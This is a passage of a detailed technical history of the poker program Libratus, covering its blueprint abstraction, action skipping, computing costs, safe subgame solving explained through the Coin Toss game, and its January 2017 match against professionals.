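| Pre-flop | 169 | 169 | 1 |
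| Flop | 1,286,792 | 1,286,792 | 1 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2.5 million | 22 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 1.25 million | 1,943 |

The river has half as many groups as the turn, although it has 44 times as many hands. This is probably because there are far more possible betting sequences by the river, and the blueprint must include a separate strategy for every group after every sequence. Brown and Sandholm give the example of grouping a king-high flush with a queen-high flush. They acknowledge that the difference between such hands can decide who wins at the highest level, but the blueprint didn't have to distinguish them, because Libratus considered every hand separately when it recomputed its strategy on the turn and river.

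The grouping method resembled the one in Tartanian7, which accounted for how a hand might develop as well as its current strength. On the turn, a middling pair and four cards to a flush might both win 40% of the time. But the pair will still be middling after most river cards, while the other hand will become either very strong or nearly worthless. A player should bet them differently, so it makes sense to put them in different groups.

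A player can have nearly 20,000 legal actions at a decision point, and the abstraction included only a few of them. Most of the bets were simple fractions or multiples of the pot, which the developers chose based on the sizes used most often by the best programs in earlier computer competitions. For the first few actions of a hand, they used an algorithm that adjusted the bet sizes until no small change improved them. They also included more bet sizes for the opponent than for Libratus, because Libratus can choose another size if one of its own is missing, but has to round an opponent's bet that isn't in the abstraction. Rounding can leave it with the wrong pot size, as happened with Claudico.

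Although Libratus considered only a limited set of bet sizes, it used a far wider range than people do. Sandholm and Brown said that humans typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot and can manage only one or two sizes at a time. Libratus could bet from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, and could balance its hands across about ten sizes.

Libratus computed its blueprint without records of human play, using "just the rules of the game," as Sandholm told the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), which provided the computer. He compared this approach to shadow boxing and then stepping into the ring with Mike Tyson. Libratus kept its regrets in an enormous table, with one entry for each action at each decision point of the abstraction, and used no neural network.

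It's less clear that the blueprint was made without knowledge of poker. Brown and Sandholm wrote that their techniques "do not use expert domain knowledge" and weren't specific to the game. This is fair for CFR, which works on any game with suitable rules. But the bet sizes came from studying other poker programs, and the card groups came from methods that researchers had refined on poker for years. Later in 2018, Brown and Sandholm themselves, writing with Lerer and another colleague in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, described abstraction as often manual and specific to one domain. They added that designing a good abstraction requires knowing the equilibrium that the abstraction is supposed to help find. To avoid these problems, they replaced the table with a neural network that estimates regrets in the full game.

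### Skipping bad actions

In ordinary Monte Carlo CFR, the traverser tries every action on every visit, even actions that have done terribly thousands of times, such as raising with a two and a seven before the flop. The algorithm can't delete these actions, because they may improve as both players' strategies change, as the bet did in Brown's example. But because neither player can win or lose more than 20,000 chips in a hand, one visit can raise an action's regret by at most 40,000. An action with a regret of −4 million therefore needs at least 100 visits to become positive, and the player would never choose it before then.

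Brown and Sandholm had already used this fact in regret-based pruning, which temporarily stops exploring such actions. In *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016), they proved that a version of it eventually discards every action that is not part of a best response to some equilibrium. In their experiments, it cut the memory CFR needed by about a factor of ten.

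Libratus used a looser version that skips actions at random. When the regret R(a) for an action is below some negative threshold C, the traverser explores it with probability

K / [K + C − R(a)],

where K is a positive constant. Take C = −1,000 and K = 1,000 for illustration. An action with a regret of −1,000 still gets explored every time, one with −2,000 half the time and one with −10,000 a tenth of the time. The formula would give 1% for a regret of −100,000, but the developers set a minimum of 2% so that the algorithm would notice if a bad action started to improve. The minimum applies to the whole path rather than to each step. If the traverser had only a 10% chance of exploring the action that led to a decision point, each action there has at least a 20% chance. The algorithm used skipping only in the second half of its iterations, once the regrets had become more informative.

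Skipping an action barely affects the other calculations, because an action with negative regret normally has zero probability and contributes nothing to the average value at that point. It also saves a lot of computation, since the algorithm skips everything that could have followed the action. In practice this made Monte Carlo CFR three times as fast, which let the developers solve a larger abstraction than they otherwise could have. However, unlike the earlier methods, the random version has not been proven to converge to an equilibrium.

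Skipping also reduced a problem with grouping hands. All the hands in a group share one set of regrets, so an update for one changes the strategy for all. If their best strategies differ, the hands in effect "fight" over the group's strategy, as Brown and Sandholm put it. The problem is worse because the traverser tries every action. A player who holds a two and a seven should almost always fold before the flop, but the traverser also plays that hand through to the river, where it is grouped with hands that a sensible player might hold. Without skipping, updates from the two and seven count as much as updates from the realistic hands, but with skipping the traverser may explore that path only 2% of the time, so the group's strategy can fit the realistic hands better.

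This has much the same effect as making the groups smaller, but uses no more memory. In Pluribus, which had only 200 groups per round after the first, an average group on the flop contained 6,434 hands, and skipping let the algorithm visit many of those hands only 5% as often. Unlike Libratus, which skipped actions everywhere, Pluribus did not skip them on the river, because there are no later groups for skipping to improve.

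Grouping hands weakens the theory behind CFR in another way, because CFR's guarantees assume perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they have seen. Libratus's abstraction discarded some details of the earlier cards to save memory for the current ones. A river group might contain one hand that was already strong on the flop and another that became strong only with the last card. Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012) proved in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* that CFR still works for a certain class of abstractions that discard information. In experiments on three small games, including a dice form of poker, discarding information saved a lot of memory and increased regret only slightly. Nobody has shown that Libratus's abstraction belongs to that class, so the case for its blueprint is mostly empirical.

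### Which decisions came from the blueprint

Libratus normally played the pre-flop and the flop from the blueprint. On the turn and river, it used the blueprint only to estimate how much each hand was worth, and computed its strategy during play. In the hand that Dong Kim won with a straight, Libratus's call before the flop and its bet of 274 chips on the flop, exactly half the pot, would have come from the blueprint. Its later bets, including the one of nearly 15,000 on the river, would have come from calculations made during play.

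The exception was situations before the turn in which nobody could bet or raise further, such as when the opponent had moved all-in. The rest of the hand is then simple enough to solve immediately, using the true size of the pot. Claudico's fold with an ace and a four after putting in half its chips appears to have been a decision of this kind.

Otherwise, Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets in the first two rounds, as Claudico had. Its abstraction included many bet sizes for those rounds, which kept the errors smaller, and the self-improver added more sizes during the match. Recomputing the strategy on the flop would probably not have helped. With so much of the hand left to play, the program would have had to group hands together to finish in time, whereas the blueprint already treated every flop hand separately.

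The developers computed several blueprints, and Libratus switched between them depending on whether it acted first and how its opponents opened the betting.

### The cost of the computing

Published figures for the computing used for Libratus range from 3 million to 25 million core hours, where a core hour is one processor core running for an hour. Most of these figures are consistent with each other because they measure different things.

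*Libratus*, a short conference paper by Brown and Sandholm, gives the total of 25 million core hours. Libratus ran on Bridges, a supercomputer at PSC whose ordinary machines each had 28 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. The program used only 14 of the 28 cores because memory access was the main bottleneck. The 25 million includes the idle cores, and leaving them out roughly halves every figure.

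| Purpose | Million core hours, all 28 cores | Million core hours, 14 cores in use |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and evaluation | 13 | about 6 |
| Abstraction and blueprint | 6 | 3 |
| Solving the rest of the hand during play | 3 | 1.5 |
| Self-improver | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 25 | about 12 |

According to Brown's slides, training took 3 million core hours and cost about $100,000. The core-hour figure matches the blueprint alone, counting only working cores. The developers computed the blueprint on 196 machines with a total of 2,744 working cores, which would take about 46 days to reach 3 million core hours.

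The most common figure in the press is 15 million core hours. It appears in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the match, which also mentions 2.5 petabytes of data, and in Feldman (2017), *Bridges Supercomputer Used to Build AI Model for Beating Humans at Poker*, an article from the first days of play. PSC's *Life Isn't Chess—Times Six* repeats it and says that the work took two months. Since the figure was already public when the match began, it can only describe the preparation. The table's entries for experiments and the blueprint add up to 19 million, including idle cores. The other 4 million may be later work, such as evaluating the program after the match. Communications of the ACM mistakenly reported that Libratus used 25 million core hours during play and at night, when only about 6 million of them went on the match itself.

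The numbers of machines differ for a similar reason. Sandholm and Brown mentioned 196 machines in their public question-and-answer session, which is the number that computed the blueprint. Together they had about 25 terabytes of memory. PSC's figure of about 600 describes the match. Each of the four professionals could play two hands at once, and each of these eight games used 50 machines, making 400. The self-improver used another 196 during the day, for a total of 596. At night, when nobody was playing, it worked on three bet sizes at once and used 588. (Sandholm and Brown also said that each machine had 24 cores. This looks like a slip, since their papers say 28.)

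Feldman's figure of 2 to 3 million core hours for Claudico probably exaggerates the gap in computing between it and Libratus. It suggests that Libratus took at least five times as much computing to build, but it seems to leave out Claudico's experiments. Claudico's 961 cores would have reached 2 to 3 million core hours in three to four months, about as long as its main calculation took. The matching figure for Libratus is 3 million, or 6 million with the idle cores, so the extra computing for its blueprint was fairly modest. When Libratus used the blueprint alone for the whole hand, it did no better than Baby Tartanian8, the team's program from the year before.

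## Solving the rest of the hand during play

When a hand reached the turn, Libratus stopped following its blueprint and computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand, much as Claudico had done on the river. But Claudico's method can produce a strategy worse than the one it replaces, and much of the research behind Libratus went into avoiding this.

Researchers call the remaining part of the game a subgame. It consists of everything that can follow a given sequence of public cards and bets, for all the private hands the players might hold.

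### Coin Toss

In their 2017 paper on subgame solving, Brown and Sandholm use a small game, Coin Toss, to explain the difficulty. Suppose Anna and Ben play it. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only Anna sees the result. She can then sell the coin or play. Selling wins her $0.50 if the coin landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. If she plays, Ben guesses how the coin landed, and she loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong. Ben can also forfeit, but he should never do so because it gives Anna $1 either way.

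Ben's subgame begins when Anna decides to play. If he always guesses heads, she sells when the coin is heads for $0.50 and plays when it is tails for $1, an average of $0.75. If he always guesses tails, she plays when the coin is heads and wins $1, and sells when it is tails and loses $0.50, an average of $0.25. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. Playing then earns Anna 1/4 × (−1) + 3/4 × 1 = $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, the same as selling. She averages zero, and Ben can't push her lower because she could always sell.

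Now suppose that selling wins $0.50 with tails and costs $0.50 with heads. Ben should then guess heads three quarters of the time, although nothing in his subgame has changed. He therefore can't find the right strategy by looking at the subgame alone. (In a later passage of the published paper, Brown and Sandholm accidentally swap the two probabilities for the original game. If Ben guessed heads three quarters of the time there, Anna would average $0.50.)

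Suppose Ben starts with a poor blueprint in which he guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits. In the same blueprint, Anna plays three quarters of the time when she has heads and half the time when she has tails. The table shows Ben's strategy under each method and how much Anna could win if she knew it. With heads she can always get $0.50 by selling and never does better by playing, so the methods differ only in how much she can get with tails.

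| Ben's method | Guesses heads | Guesses tails | Anna's winnings with tails | Anna's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| Resolving | at least 1/2 | at least 1/4 | $0 to $0.50 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | $0.25 | $0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 1/2 | 1/2 | $0 | $0.25 |
| Solving with accurate equilibrium values | 1/4 | 3/4 | −$0.50 | $0 |

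### Unsafe solving

The simplest method, which Claudico used, assumes that Anna has followed the blueprint so far. If she has, the coin is heads with probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 60% when she plays, and Ben should guess heads every time. But if Anna instead plays only with tails, she wins every time she plays, and her average rises from $0.50 to $0.75. The method is called "unsafe" because Ben's attempt to improve his strategy can make it worse, as it does here.

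A better blueprint doesn't necessarily help. In an equilibrium of Coin Toss, Anna plays equally often with heads and tails, since otherwise Ben could profit by always guessing the more likely side. If Ben's blueprint contained that strategy for Anna, he would conclude that the coin was equally likely to be heads or tails. Every guess would then break even, so he would have no reason to choose the one mixture of guesses that protects him. He might guess heads every time and lose $0.75 to an opponent who noticed.

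### Letting the opponent opt out

Resolving, which Burch, Johanson and Bowling of the Alberta group introduced in 2014, makes no assumption about what Anna did earlier. Ben solves an augmented subgame, which adds a decision for Anna at the start of the real subgame. She sees the coin and can either enter the subgame or opt out and take a fixed payoff. The payoff is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails, which is what she could win with each by playing optimally against Ben's blueprint.

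Anna can always opt out, so she gets at least these payoffs. Ben can hold her to them by playing his blueprint. Any solution therefore leaves her no better off with either coin than she was against the blueprint, so Ben can't become more exploitable. Guessing heads every time, for instance, can't be a solution, because Anna would enter with tails and win $1 instead of $0.50.

But Ben's exploitability may not go down either. Once Anna prefers to opt out, Ben gains nothing in the augmented game by making entry less attractive. The blueprint is therefore a solution, including its pointless forfeits, and so is any other strategy in which Ben guesses heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time. Resolving was originally meant to save memory, so this wasn't a problem. A program could store only the values at the start of a subgame and reconstruct a strategy when it needed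 one.

Maxmargin, which Schmid and four colleagues published in 2016, makes Ben go further. The margin for a coin (or in poker, for a hand) is Anna's opt-out payoff minus the most she can win by entering. Ben chooses the strategy that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. If he guesses heads with probability h and never forfeits, playing is worth 1 − 2h to Anna with heads and 2h − 1 with tails. The margins are

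- heads: 0 − (1 − 2h) = 2h − 1
- tails: 0.5 − (2h − 1) = 1.5 − 2h

They are equal, at $0.25, when h = 5/8. Anna can still sell with heads for $0.50 and play with tails for $0.25, so she averages $0.375.

Maxmargin is not always better than Resolving, though researchers long assumed it was. Coin Toss is a counterexample, because Resolving might happen to pick equal guesses, which hold Anna to $0.25. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, showed that Resolving can do better even when the program knows all the relevant values exactly. The solutions to an augmented subgame are equally good within it, but some can be much better than others in the full game.

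Their remedy is to assume that the opponent sometimes enters the subgame by mistake, holding each hand in proportion to how often it would get there under the blueprint. In three small games, this sometimes cut exploitability by more than half. Combined with Resolving, it did about as well as unsafe solving, but without the risk of doing worse than the blueprint. In Coin Toss it would move Ben towards heads, as unsafe solving does, but the opt-out payoffs would stop him at three quarters. Anna would average $0.50, no improvement on the blueprint but better for Ben than $0.75. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) still uses the opt-out decision itself.

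### Gifts

Maxmargin makes Ben guard against Anna playing with heads, which she has no reason to do. Against his blueprint, she wins nothing on average by playing with heads, but she could have sold the coin for $0.50, so playing would give Ben a gift of $0.50. He can therefore let her winnings from playing with heads rise by up to $0.50 without giving her a reason to prefer playing, and concentrate on tails.

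Brown and Sandholm's Reach subgame solving does this by adding the gift to the opt-out payoff. The payoff for heads rises from $0 to $0.50, while the payoff for tails stays at $0.50 because playing with tails was not a mistake. The margins are now 2h − 0.5 and 1.5 − 2h, which are equal when h = 1/2, and Anna's average falls to $0.25.

In hold'em, an opponent who still holds a two and a seven on the turn has already lost money, on average, by not folding before the flop. Earlier safe methods would still protect against that hand as fully as against any other, which made them weaker against hands the opponent was likely to have.

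A program must not use the same gift twice. Suppose that after Anna plays, a second coin flip, which both players see, leads to one of two identical subgames. If Ben recomputed his strategy in only one of them, he could let Anna win as much as $1 there with heads, because she would reach it only half the time and playing would still be worth no more than $0.50 overall. If he did the same in both, playing with heads would be worth $1, and she would stop selling. A program that recomputes its strategy in whichever subgame comes up is in effect recomputing all of them, so Ben can allow her only $0.50 in each.

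A gift can also be smaller than it looks. If selling led to another subgame, and Ben's improved strategy there cut the value of selling with heads from $0.50 to $0.25, half the gift would disappear. For their strongest guarantee, Brown and Sandholm use a lower bound on each gift. Libratus instead used estimates from its most recent solution and kept a running total for every hand the opponent might hold. According to the supplement to Brown and Sandholm's 2018 paper, it set the total to zero after its first calculation on the turn. It therefore wouldn't have counted the mistake of keeping a two and a seven before the flop.

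### Estimates instead of upper bounds

So far, each opt-out payoff has been the most Anna could win against Ben's blueprint. Brown and Sandholm describe such payoffs as upper bounds, because a perfect opponent takes advantage of every flaw in the blueprint. These payoffs guarantee that Ben does no worse than before, but they also keep him close to a bad strategy, and in practice they made programs play too cautiously. Safe methods had existed for about three years when Libratus played, but developers didn't use them because unsafe solving did substantially better in matches between programs.

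Suppose instead Ben knows that playing against his best strategy would be worth $0.50 to Anna with heads and −$0.50 with tails. If he uses these values as the opt-out payoffs, 1 − 2h must be at most 0.5 and 2h − 1 must be at most −0.5. Only h = 1/4 satisfies both, so knowing the two values is enough for Ben to find his best strategy, which holds Anna to an average of zero.

A poker program doesn't know these values either, so Libratus estimated them using the average winnings that its blueprint calculation had recorded for each of the opponent's hands. This can work because a poor strategy may still give a good estimate of the game's value. In one small version of no-limit hold'em, Brown and Sandholm calculated that a perfect player in the better position wins 37 mbb/hand. They then solved an abstraction only 0.02% as large as the game. A perfect opponent could beat the resulting strategies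 by 112 mbb/hand in one position and 21 in the other, yet the value calculated from the abstraction for the better position was 35 mbb/hand, close to the true 37.

This is encouraging, but it is a single average for a whole game. Subgame solving needs a good estimate for each hand in each subgame, so errors that cancel out in the average can still matter.

Even fairly good estimates can lead to a poor choice of strategy if the program treats them as exact. Suppose the estimated opt-out payoffs for two of the opponent's hands are 1 and 10. One strategy would limit those hands to 0.99 and 9.99, and another to 1.01 and 0. The methods above would choose the first because the second lets one hand slightly exceed its estimate, but the second is almost certainly better. Brown and Sandholm instead treat each opt-out payoff as a random amount centred on the estimate, so that a tiny excess matters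 little. They used this refinement in their experiments on small games, but their published pseudocode for Libratus doesn't include it.

### The theorem and its limits

When the payoffs are estimates, the new strategy is no longer guaranteed to be at least as hard to exploit as the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm instead prove a theorem about Estimated-Maxmargin, their name for Maxmargin with estimated payoffs.

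Let σ be a player's blueprint, and let σ\* be the least exploitable strategy that the player could get by changing σ only inside a set of subgames that don't overlap. Suppose that the program estimates how much a perfect opponent would win against σ\* with each hand in each subgame, and that no estimate is off by more than Δ. If the player applies Estimated-Maxmargin to every subgame that comes up, the resulting strategy σ′ satisfies

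exp(σ′) ≤ exp(σ\*) + 2Δ.

The solution and the estimates each contribute one Δ to the bound. If the player used σ\* in a subgame, the opponent would win at most Δ more than the estimate with any hand, so every margin would be at least −Δ. Estimated-Maxmargin maximizes the smallest margin, so its margins are also at least −Δ. The opponent therefore wins at most Δ more than the estimate, which is at most Δ more than the true value, for a total of at most 2Δ with any hand. The opponent's result over the whole game is an average over the hands and subgames that come up, so it also rises by at most 2Δ.

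For example, suppose Ben estimates the value of playing at $0.40 with heads and −$0.40 with tails, instead of $0.50 and −$0.50. Then Δ is $0.10, and the theorem limits Anna's average to at most $0.20. Ben guesses heads 30% of the time, and Anna averages only $0.05 by selling with heads and playing with tails. But if he used his poor blueprint's values of $0 and $0.50, Δ would be $1. The limit would then be $2 a game, which is useless because Anna can never win more than $1.

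The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, though the abstraction used for the blueprint may discard information, as Libratus's did. It also requires that the program actually maximise the smallest margin, which is guaranteed if the program solves the subgame without abstraction. An earlier version also required all actions to be public, as they are in poker.

This guarantee is quite limited for Libratus, because σ\* differs from the blueprint only inside the subgames and so keeps any mistakes the blueprint makes before the flop and on the flop. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) explain in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that solving subgames that early in a hand required too much computation for Libratus to do during play.

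Nobody knows how large Δ was for Libratus, either. Because Δ is the largest error for any hand in any subgame, one bad estimate can make the bound too loose to be useful. If Libratus misjudged one hand in one subgame by 100 chips, Δ would be at least 1,000 mbb. The theorem would then allow Libratus's exploitability to exceed that of σ\* by 2,000 mbb/hand, more than twice what a player loses by folding every hand. The actual effect of such an error would be tiny because the subgame would hardly ever come up, but the theorem doesn't take that into account.

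Libratus also departed from the method in the theorem in two ways. Its subgames treated every hand separately but included only a limited set of bet sizes, so they contained some abstraction. Its pseudocode, like Resolving, lets the opponent choose with each hand whether to enter the subgame or opt out, instead of maximising the smallest margin as Maxmargin does. Brown and Sandholm had found that Resolving did far better than Maxmargin in practice when the payoffs were estimates.

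Libratus used unsafe solving when it first reached the turn, and safe solving only in response to the opponent's later bets and raises. This saved memory, because unsafe solving needs only the probability that each hand would reach the turn, which Libratus could calculate from its strategy for the first two rounds. Safe solving would also have needed a stored value for every hand in every situation at the start of the turn, making the blueprint about 50 times larger. In medium-sized experiments, unsafe solving had competed well and had usually not been very exploitable.

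The safe calculations that followed couldn't repair a mistake made at this point, because they took their opt-out payoffs from the most recent solution instead of the original blueprint. Any weakness from the unsafe calculation therefore became part of the standard they had to meet. No theorem shows that Libratus as it played was less exploitable than its own blueprint. Brown and Sandholm's statement that nested subgame solving "comes with a provable safety guarantee" is true of an idealised version.

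### Answering the opponent's actual bet

From the turn onwards, Libratus didn't round unfamiliar bets as Claudico had. It added the actual bet to the game and solved the subgame that followed it. If the opponent bet or raised again, it did the same thing again, using the latest solution as its new blueprint. This is nested subgame solving. (DeepStack, the rival program from Alberta, used a similar method.)

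The opt-out payoff lets Libratus respond to a bet size that its existing strategy doesn't cover. Suppose the strategy covers bets of 100 and 200, and the opponent bets 150. With a pair of kings, the opponent could have expected to win 400 chips by betting 100 or 430 by betting 200. Libratus sets the opt-out payoff for kings at 430, the higher of the two, and sets the payoff for every other hand the same way. It then looks for a response to the bet of 150 that gives the opponent no more with any hand than that hand's opt-out payoff. If it finds one, the opponent has gained nothing by betting 150.

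This works well if the known bet sizes include a nearly optimal action for every hand. Brown and Sandholm found that a small number of sizes was generally enough. Few unusual bets will be much better for an opponent than the ordinary ones if the program responds correctly.

Unsafe solving can't begin immediately after an unfamiliar bet, because the blueprint doesn't show which hands the opponent would bet that way. The program would have to go back to the point just before the bet and solve for all the opponent's options there, which takes longer.

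The hand that Dong Kim won with a straight shows the order of events. The pot held 1,096 chips when the turn card came. Libratus would have solved the turn and river together with unsafe solving, and its bet of 274 came from that solution. Kim's raise to 3,151 would have started a second, safe calculation that included that exact raise. For each pair of cards Kim might have had, the opt-out payoff would have depended on his expected winnings with them in the first calculation. Kim didn't bet again, so Libratus's river bet of nearly 15,000 would also have come from the second calculation.

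The solver was a heavily optimised version of CFR+ that updated all the opponent's possible hands at once. It ran for 1,000 iterations if the pot held at most 1,600 chips, and for 1,900 if it held more. Mistakes in large pots cost more chips, and subgames with large pots were also quicker to work through because less betting was left.

Solving during play also let Libratus vary its own bet sizes. The first time it solved a subgame in a hand, it raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random percentage between 0 and 8, and kept that change for the rest of the hand. A half-pot bet into a pot of 1,000 chips could therefore be anything from 460 to 540. This was meant to make opponents keep adapting, since they could no longer study one bet size in the evening and expect to see it again the next day.

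### Tests on small games

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in three games small enough for an exact calculation. Two end after the betting on the flop and one after the betting on the turn. Players had only two bet sizes, which both sides knew, and the program solved a subgame once, at the start of the last round. The table gives exploitability in mbb/hand.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
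|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in every game. Unsafe solving did much better in the small two-round game and nearly as well in the three-round game, but in the large two-round game it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint.

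All three figures for the small game are ten times those in the 2017 paper. The 2017 figures are probably right, because that paper also tested a much cruder blueprint for the same game and found an exploitability of only 88.7. A blueprint with 150 times as many card groups shouldn't be more exploitable than that. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between methods.

The 2017 paper also has results from the large two-round game for more methods and for blueprints of different quality, again in mbb/hand.

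| Method | 200 card groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Resolving with estimates | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| The same, with gifts and random payoffs | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving did well with the two poor blueprints and failed with the best one. Kubíček and colleagues later found that its results also got worse in other games as the blueprint improved. One possible reason, suggested by the equilibrium version of Coin Toss, is that many responses look equally good against a well-balanced opponent, and most of them are exploitable. This is a little worrying for Libratus, whose blueprint was very detailed up to the point where it used unsafe solving, but nobody has measured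 whether the problem affected it.

Most of the improvement over the older safe methods came from estimates. Gifts made little difference in the strict version, because a program has to divide them among 1,755 possible flops and most of the gifts go to waste. Brown and Sandholm got better results by ignoring the division and multiplying the gifts by 1,755, which lowered the last figure in the table from 9.8 to 8.8. But in a separate test, multiplying them by 100,000 was worse than using no gifts.

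The method in the last row is also called "safe" solving in the 2018 paper. The term is slightly too strong, because with estimated payoffs the method could in principle do worse than the blueprint, although it never did in these tests.

A second experiment measured how much rounding bets weakens a strategy. Brown and Sandholm used a small game with bets of half the pot, three quarters of the pot and the whole pot, and gave one player a strategy that left out the middle size. They didn't group cards, so any extra weakness had to come from the missing bet. When the player rounded that bet with the formula Claudico had used, a perfect opponent could win 1,465 mbb/hand, nearly twice what the player would have lost by folding every hand. With nested safe solving, the opponent could win 119 mbb/hand.

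Nested unsafe solving brought it down to 148, so most of the gain came from responding to the actual bet, and relatively little came from safety. The real game is harder in one respect, because an opponent can choose from thousands of missing bet sizes instead of one. But the experiment supports the professionals' view that rounding was a serious weakness in Claudico, and it shows that a program could remove most of that weakness without adding more bet sizes in advance.

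### Against Baby Tartanian8

To test Libratus in the full game, Brown and Sandholm played it against Baby Tartanian8, their program from the year before. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb/hand, with a 95% margin of error of 15, so the two were about equally strong. When they removed actions the blueprint rarely took, the blueprint won by 18 mbb/hand, with a margin of error of 21.

Removing rare actions often helps against an opponent that doesn't adapt, since many of them are left over from an unfinished calculation. But it can give information away. Suppose a program limps with 6% of its bad hands and 4% of its good ones. If it drops every action with a probability below 5%, it will limp only with bad hands, and an observant opponent will know that a limp means a bad hand. The developers had seen this problem in Claudico. In the first two rounds, Libratus therefore dropped an action only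 if every hand took it less than 4% of the time. It dropped no actions on the turn and river.

With nested subgame solving, Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand. Baby Tartanian8 rounded unfamiliar bet sizes, so Libratus might have won simply by betting amounts that its opponent handled badly. To check, the developers limited Libratus to sizes that needed no rounding. It still won by 59 ± 28 mbb/hand, so nearly all of its advantage came from playing better with ordinary bets. For comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the 2016 competition by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20 mbb/hand.

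Testing Libratus over enough complete hands would have taken too long, because it had to stop and calculate in each one. The developers instead measured the blueprint's results, which was quick, and then picked 200 situations at the start of the turn from hands the two programs had played. For each situation, they calculated Libratus's average winnings with and without subgame solving, over all the cards the players might hold. Subgame solving did better in 190 of the 200. In one, with two nines and two fives on the table, it turned an average loss of 1,051 mbb into an average win of 125 mbb.

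These results are good evidence that subgame solving made Libratus stronger, and Brown, Sandholm and Amos later called nested solving the key breakthrough behind its superhuman play. The results are weaker evidence of how Libratus would do against people, because Baby Tartanian8 played a fixed strategy and did not search for weaknesses, whereas the four professionals would have 20 days to find some.

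## The match in Pittsburgh, January 2017

Libratus played four professionals from 11 to 30 January 2017 at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh, where Claudico had lost 20 months earlier. Dong Kim and Jason Les returned from that match, and Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay replaced Doug Polk and Bjorn Li. All four specialised in the heads-up game. Each was to play 1,500 hands a day for 20 days, for a combined total of 120,000 hands.

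### The rules

The organisers kept most of the 2015 format but increased the number of hands by half, to make luck less likely to leave the result in doubt. Each player played two hands at a time to fit them in. The players again formed pairs with mirrored cards, so each received the cards Libratus held against his partner. *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) reports that one member of each pair sat on the casino floor and the other in a separate room. They had to be apart because a player who knew his partner's cards would also have known Libratus's.

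The chips were used only to keep score. Sandholm said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Tuomas Sandholm*, that he had once looked into playing for real money, but the Pennsylvania gaming board refused. The players instead shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided the other $120,000 in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the player who did worst.

Every night the players received a record of the day's hands. It included the cards Libratus had held in each one, as Brown recalled in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). This was a big help, since poker players don't normally see the cards an opponent folds. Libratus did not use information about its opponents' cards, even when they showed them.

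Sandholm and Brown had also agreed that Libratus would not use information about how long its opponents took to act. The players were free to use Libratus's timing, but it probably didn't tell them much. New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players* reported that Libratus was slowest in small pots, because more betting was still possible. Everyone can see the size of the pot, so a delay caused by it reveals nothing about the cards.

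### Twenty days

Betting sites made Libratus the underdog at 4 to 1 or 5 to 1. Sandholm thought its chances were about even. Libratus led from the first day, and the players never overtook it as a team, but by the end of the sixth day they were only about 50,000 chips behind. Les told Engadget that the players "were feeling really confident."

That night the professionals decided to re-raise before the flop with every hand. Players call this three-betting, because the blind counts as the first bet and the raise as the second. Players normally three-bet with very good hands, and Kim said they would never play this way online. But Les said they had reason to think a three-bet of one specific size would work well against Libratus. They were presumably looking for the weakness that had hurt Claudico, since Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bet sizes before the flop.

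The plan failed badly. Les and Kim thought they had also been unlucky, but they never got close again.

| Point in the match | Hands played | Libratus's lead in chips |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 23,340 | 159,288 |
| End of day 6 | about 33,000 | about 50,000 |
| End of day 9 | 49,240 | 459,154 |
| End of day 16 | about 95,000 | 1,194,402 |
| Start of day 20 | over 115,000 | about 1,560,000 |
| End of day 20 | 120,000 | 1,766,250 |

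(The hand counts for days 6 and 16 are estimates from the pace of play. The first lead comes from IBTimes UK's *Is man or machine better at poker?*, and the one for day 9 from Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*.)

Sandholm noticed that the players became more aggressive early in each hand as the match went on. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, he said they did this to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus computed its strategy during play. By the last two days, the players mainly wanted to finish the remaining hands. Kim said he had played "really bad" on one of the last days because he was upset. Les told Aupperlee (2017), in *No bluff*, that it was demoralising to feel that everything he did was losing.

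### Tiny bets and huge ones

Libratus's bets ranged from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. It also limped and made donk bets, which are bets into the opponent who made the last raise in the previous round. Poker books advise against both. In the hand that Kim won with a straight, Libratus called his raise before the flop and then made a donk bet of 274 chips on the flop.

Anna and Ben's game shows how a huge bet can make sense. The table shows the general solution for three bet sizes, again with a pot of 100 chips and an even chance that Anna has the winning hand.

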